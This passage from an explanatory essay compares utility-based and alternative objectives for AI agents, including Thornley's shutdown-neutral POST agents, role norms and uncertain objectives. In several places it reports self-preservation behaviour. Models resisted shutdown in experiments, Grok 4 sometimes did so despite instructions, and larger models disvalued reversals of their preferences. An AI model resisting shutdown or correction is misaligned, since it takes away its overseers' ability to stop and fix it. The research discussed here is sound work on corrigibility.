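U(N lives in X) = a ln N + b

where a and b can differ between countries. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Ten to one is roughly the rate they found for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

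The ten-to-one rate comes from one agent's utility function, so it is not an interpersonal comparison of utility. Multiplying all of GPT-4o's utilities by seven, or adding a constant to them, would not change the rate. It describes how GPT-4o's choices trade one outcome against another, just as the weights in Harsanyi's theorem describe a group's trade-offs. We can't infer from it how much Japanese or American people want to live, or whose lives go better. Mazeika and colleagues also report that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. That too is a fact about its choices between descriptions, which it could make without having any wellbeing.

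The problem of comparison also arises between two fitted utility functions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits separate utilities to a model's choices under six personas (instructions to play a certain character) and with no persona. Each fit leaves the zero and unit of the utility scale arbitrary, so the paper uses a form of variance normalisation before comparing what the personas favour. The correlations between personas were mostly weak and never larger than 0.51. A correlation is the same on every permissible scale, so it measures how similar two utility functions are, but not whether one persona cares more than another.

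### Do the numbers predict anything else?

Ana's 0.8 for tea was useful because it predicted choices she hadn't yet been offered. A language model's utilities should likewise predict more than its answers to further questions of the same kind. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the fitting procedure for outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

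Next they told each model that its essay, translation or other piece of writing was part of a competition, and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the writing won. Sometimes the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and sometimes from the bottom third. Other language models judged the writing without knowing which third the outcome came from.

| Change in the instructions | How often the judges preferred the first version |
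|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The last figure suggests that the models did not simply ignore the sponsor, because they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. They seem to have acted on a general aversion to harm rather than on their own rankings. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side, reporting a task in which models persist for longer or shorter depending on who will receive a donation at the end.

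The rankings also change with the setting. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn an exchange rate of ten lives for one into about 25 for one, or four for one. Mazeika and colleagues had found stable utilities across seven languages and many wordings, but they hadn't given the model a different task in which the choice mattered. In a companion test about countries, the most capable of the five models was the most sensitive to context, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single set of values emerges as models improve.

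Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a method close to the one that would expose Grace's incomplete preferences. They took 100 of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Models then chose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passes against one of those other outcomes if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed between 25.3% and 54.1% of the time when they answered immediately, and between 58.2% and 74.3% when they could reason first, with the middle size doing best in both conditions.

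The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues admit, because a single stray answer in 20 can make a model fail. But they turned off the usual randomness in the models' answers, so stray answers seem unlikely to explain failure rates this high. A model has a cycle like Ruth's if it prefers A to B and an improved A to the original A, but prefers B to the improved A.

Other work suggests the same. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models give more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off survey choices than in strategic games. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' actual choices were only moderately coherent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings predict a model's preferences better than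 one does, which would make a model more like Wentworth's committees than Ana.

A utility function can summarise a current model's answers to one kind of question in one setting, often very well, but it explains much less about what the model does elsewhere. Developers who want an agent with a single, stable utility function would still have to build one, and they should ask what they would gain.

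### Six jobs for a theory

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe four uses of utility in AI research. Researchers use it to model what people want, to define rational action, to make a system serve one person, and to make it serve many. If we ask what an agent and its developers need for these purposes, we get six requirements:

1. Rank risky actions. An agent rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to, so ranking outcomes isn't enough.
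2. State a goal that training can use. Developers don't write an agent's behaviour by hand. They adjust the system automatically until it scores better on some measure, so someone has to be able to turn the goal into a measure.
3. Predict behaviour in new situations. Developers can test only a few of the situations an agent will meet.
4. Resist exploitation. Anyone who found a money pump that worked on a widely used program could run it on every copy.
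5. Stay stable on reflection. An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor might otherwise lose the goals its developers tested.
6. Combine the wishes of several people. Most systems serve many people, who often want incompatible things.

Expected utility does the first job completely, since it ranks any two gambles. It also suits training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and a program looks for numerical rewards that would explain their choices. It usually assumes that a person chooses option c with a probability proportional to

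exp(β × EU(c))

where β is her reliability, as it was for the mouse and the cheese. With β at 1, she should choose an answer worth 2 over an answer worth 1 about 73% of the time. Developers then train the system to produce answers with high rewards. The method has no way to record that a person can't rank two answers. If she picks each of them half the time, the program gives them equal rewards, just as Mazeika and colleagues treated a model's 50–50 choices as indifference.

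Expected utility theory predicts little about an agent until we know something about its utility function, as Shah's construction shows. It does better at preventing exploitation, because the known money pumps don't work on an agent that satisfies the axioms, though Bales doubts how much this protection is worth.

Stable goals are desirable only if the goals themselves are good. An agent that uses its current utility function to judge a change to that function will usually reject the change, so it has a reason to resist developers who try to correct a mistake. Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of this by describing futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more inclined to give low utility to reversals of their strongest preferences. The study didn't find that any model actually resists changes. A good replacement would keep an agent's goals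 from drifting without giving it a reason to fight correction.

As for the last requirement, a utility function for several people needs weights, and neither the axioms nor Harsanyi's theorem supplies them. The normalisation and bargaining rules that Ann and Ben tried could set the weights, but they gave four different answers.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Elliott Thornley's proposal is for agents that people can switch off. An agent with almost any goal seems to have a reason to prevent this, since it usually achieves less once it is switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. An agent can leave its off-button alone, try to stop people pressing it, or try to get it pressed. If these actions lead to shutdown with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 90%, and the agent assigns a utility of 1 to continuing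 and 0.2 to shutdown, their expected utilities are 0.6, 0.92 and 0.28. The agent therefore tries to stop people pressing the button.

Thornley proves this without assuming the full von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. His agent has transitive preferences, prefers higher chances of better results, looks ahead, satisfies a weak form of independence, and doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably cause the button to be pressed if it prefers what it expects afterward.

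An agent could escape this result by having no preference either way. Ordinary indifference would be too fragile, because any small benefit from continuing would tip the balance. Thornley wants agents to treat trajectories of different lengths as Grace treats music and law. (A trajectory is the whole history of what an agent does and what happens to it.) His condition, POST, stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories":

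An agent has a preference between two trajectories only if they have the same length.

Such an agent might prefer five steps with two coins to five steps with one coin. But it has no preference between two steps with one coin and five steps with two coins, or even five steps with a hundred coins.

In 2025 Thornley proved that an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It therefore acts as if it couldn't affect how long it runs. If it had to spend a coin to block its off-button, it would leave the button alone, because blocking it would leave the agent with one coin fewer at every trajectory length.

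Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues reported in 2026 that training can produce something like this on gridworlds, small game boards on which a program moves from square to square. The program collects coins, and it can make the game longer by stepping on a button. Thorstad describes the two scores they used. Neutrality measures how evenly the program spreads its choices over the possible lengths l:

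Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness compares the coins it collects at each length with the most that any policy could expect to collect at that length:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins at length l) / (highest possible expected coins at length l)

Suppose the program can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one.

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
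| Always lengthens the game and collects both coins | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lengthens it half the time and collects all it can | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lengthens it half the time and never collects more than one | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The reward in these experiments favours the second policy because it rises with the share of the maximum possible coins that the program collects at each length, and falls if the program has chosen that length often. The trained programs scored close to the maximum on both measures. This is encouraging, but a gridworld is far simpler than the settings in which people worry about agents resisting shutdown.

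Thorstad objects that the second policy gives up half a coin on average. If a long game offered 100 coins, the second policy would average 50.5 while the first got 100, and we could make the gap as large as we liked. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not she goes to jail, she would be richer if she hadn't paid her taxes. She forgets that paying affects whether she goes to jail.

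Thornley could accept the comparison. He wants the agent to ignore its influence over how long it runs, because an agent that values this influence may use it against the people trying to stop it. Whether the added safety is worth the lost coins then depends on how likely agents would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

Thorstad thinks the case for that danger is incomplete. An agent that cares what people want could treat a request to shut down as a sign that continuing would do harm. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of 13 models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials to finish some maths problems. A plain instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% and 2% in two of them, but only to 72% in the third, xAI's Grok 4. Another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. A developer may still not want to depend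 on an agent following instructions when the stakes are high.

POST meets most of the first requirement, since the agent still ranks gambles by expected utility apart from their effect on length. It also supports one valuable prediction, that the agent won't give up anything to avoid being switched off. To resist money pumps, the agent needs a rule like the one that protected Grace.

Stability is less certain, because an agent with no wish to keep running might still prefer, however long it runs, to leave behind a successor that goes on collecting coins and has no off-button. POST alone doesn't seem to rule this out. The proposal also doesn't tell us how to combine people's wishes, so someone still has to decide what the agent should pursue in place of coins.

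### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences as the target for AI agents. They argue that preferences are a poor guide to what people value, because people construct them from their reasons and values, often on the spot. Preferences can also be incomplete, change over time, and depend on context. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that even perfect knowledge of someone's choices wouldn't reveal her preferences without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues her goals imperfectly and one who is trying to frustrate them.

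They propose instead that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. A general assistant should do what a good assistant would do, while a system with a narrower job should meet the standards of that job. Suppose a student asks a tutoring program for the answers to her homework. A program that maximises the satisfaction of her current preferences would give her the answers, but one that follows the norms of tutoring would give her a hint.

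During training, developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer overall. Under this proposal, they could instead ask which answer is more honest, or which better respects a patient's privacy. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer and still judge it less honest than the other, and a single reward for overall preference would lose that judgement. So norms can provide something to train on, although a developer who combines several such judgements into one score has to decide how much each counts.

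Norms also make some behaviour easier to predict. We expect a good tutor not to write a student's essay, even if nobody has tested that request. The models that Trhlik and colleagues studied chose differently in different contexts. Under this approach, that isn't always a fault, because a news article and a personal video may call for different standards. But it is hard to think of a norm that would make a life in one country worth 2.47 times as much in a video script as in a news article.

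Risk is harder for this approach to handle. A norm against endangering patients doesn't settle whether a medical program should recommend a drug that helps most people but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them. A norm could include a threshold, but someone would have to choose it by weighing the benefit against the danger, and expected utility is the standard way to do that. The approach allows such calculations within a role, but doesn't require one utility function to govern everything the system does.

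Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that consistent preferences within a task can be enough to avoid exploitation. That seems plausible if the tasks stay separate. A program that prefers A to B as a buyer and B to A as a seller could lose money if someone trades with it in both roles, unless a wider norm prevents this. They also don't claim that an agent would keep its norms after reflecting on them. People change their minds about what their jobs require, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because another view suits them.

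The proposal is most attractive where several people are involved. If patients, doctors and hospitals can agree on how a medical program should behave, nobody has to decide how many units of one person's utility equal a unit of another's. They can also agree on different norms for different systems, instead of relying on one sum of utility for all of humanity. They still have to bargain to reach agreement, and people who can easily do without the system will have more influence over its norms, just as Ben gained influence over the holiday when he could go hiking alone.

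### Objectives with gaps

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have utility functions. He starts from results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that no ranking can satisfy four conditions, which I simplify slightly:

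- Quality: some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- Inequality aversion: it is at least as good to give everyone the same low welfare as to have a few people much higher and enough people slightly lower.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations have the same size and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
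- Dominance addition: it doesn't make things worse to benefit everyone who exists and add people whose lives are worth living.

To see the conflict, suppose that welfare of 100 is very high and welfare of 1, 2 or 3 is barely worth living. Let the 1,000 people in W have high enough welfare to meet the first condition, and let n be large.

| World | Population |
|---|---|
| W | 1,000 people at 100 |
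| X | The same 1,000 at 101, and n more at 1 |
| Y | 1,000 + n people at 2 |
| Z | 1,000 + n people at 3 |

Dominance addition implies that X is at least as good as W. Inequality aversion implies that Y is at least as good as X if n is large enough, and egalitarian dominance implies that Z is better than Y. So Z is better than W, but quality requires W to be at least as good as Z.

Some philosophers respond by giving up a condition, most often quality. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about it. Learning the ranking from human judgements doesn't help, because people who find all four conditions compelling will make judgements that form the same cycle. He proposes building uncertainty into the system's objective instead.

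One way is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that leaving only one pair unranked is never enough. If the system accepts the first three comparisons, transitivity already makes Z better than W, so it can't treat that pair as unranked. It has to leave at least two of the four pairs unranked, for example X and Y as well as W and Z.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 25% or more. A system that gives each condition a 90% probability of holding is therefore inconsistent, because its probabilities of breaking them add up to only 40%. For a cycle of n steps, at least one of the probabilities must be 1/n or more.

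A system whose objective leaves some options unranked still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for an option that is clearly better, treat the unranked options as equal, or do research to settle the question. If the system has a probability that each option is best, it could take the most likely one when it leads by some margin, and otherwise ask. With a margin of 20 percentage points, it would act when the probabilities are 70% and 30%, and ask when they are 55% and 45%.

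Treating unranked options as equal would expose a system to the money pump that threatened Grace. Doing nothing avoids that loss, but in a hospital it may be the worst option. Asking a person seems best when there is time, though that person may be unable to rank the options either.

Eckersley also thinks uncertainty would make powerful systems safer. He conjectures that a powerful agent whose open-ended objective is certain will almost always try to disable other agents, since they might get in its way. An agent with an uncertain objective would do so only if the others threatened a wide range of goals. He doesn't prove either conjecture.

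Uncertainty about what people want can give a program a reason to accept human control. Suppose a program thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the people it serves and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets a person who knows the plan's real value decide, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected value is 6. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game of this kind, in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences and can defer to the human.

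But the program in this example still maximises expected utility. It treats uncertainty about which outcomes people value like any other uncertainty, by averaging over the possibilities. So uncertainty about a goal doesn't by itself remove the utility function. If an agent has a probability for each of several objectives and can put them on a common scale, it can combine them into one function that resolves conflicts between them. Eckersley needs the stronger claim that some objectives have no common scale. This is plausible for the same reasons that Ann's and Ben's utilities are hard to compare, but it doesn't follow from his theorems. The conditions in those theorems conflict even when we can compare everyone's welfare exactly.

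His objectives meet the second requirement fairly well, since a program could learn probabilities for comparisons from many people's judgements. They also let us combine people's wishes where everyone's principles agree. They meet the first requirement less well, because they rank states of the world, not gambles. Sets of utility functions extend the idea of unranked options to gambles, while geometric rationality gives a complete ranking, but each needs further choices about weights or zero points. An uncertain agent may also lose the caution that made it safe if it researches a hard question and becomes confident of the answer.

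The table compares the three proposals with expected utility.

| Requirement | Expected utility | POST agents | Norms for a role | Uncertain objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank risky actions | Yes, every pair | Yes, apart from effects on length | Only where a norm covers the risk | Ranks outcomes, with gaps, but not gambles |
| State a trainable goal | Yes, if one score can capture it | Yes, on small game boards so far | Partly, through judgements about each norm | Plausibly, from many people's comparisons |
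| Predict new behaviour | Only if we know the function | Predicts that the agent won't pay to avoid shutdown | As far as the norms are clear | Predicts when the agent will hesitate |
| Resist exploitation | Yes, against known money pumps | Yes, if it keeps track of options it turned down | Plausible within a role, open across roles | Depends on how it treats unranked options |
| Stay stable on reflection | Usually, but with a reason to resist correction | Open, especially for successors | Open | Open, since research may remove the uncertainty |
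| Combine several people's wishes | Yes, once someone chooses the weights | Open | Yes, if people can agree on the norms | Only where their principles agree |
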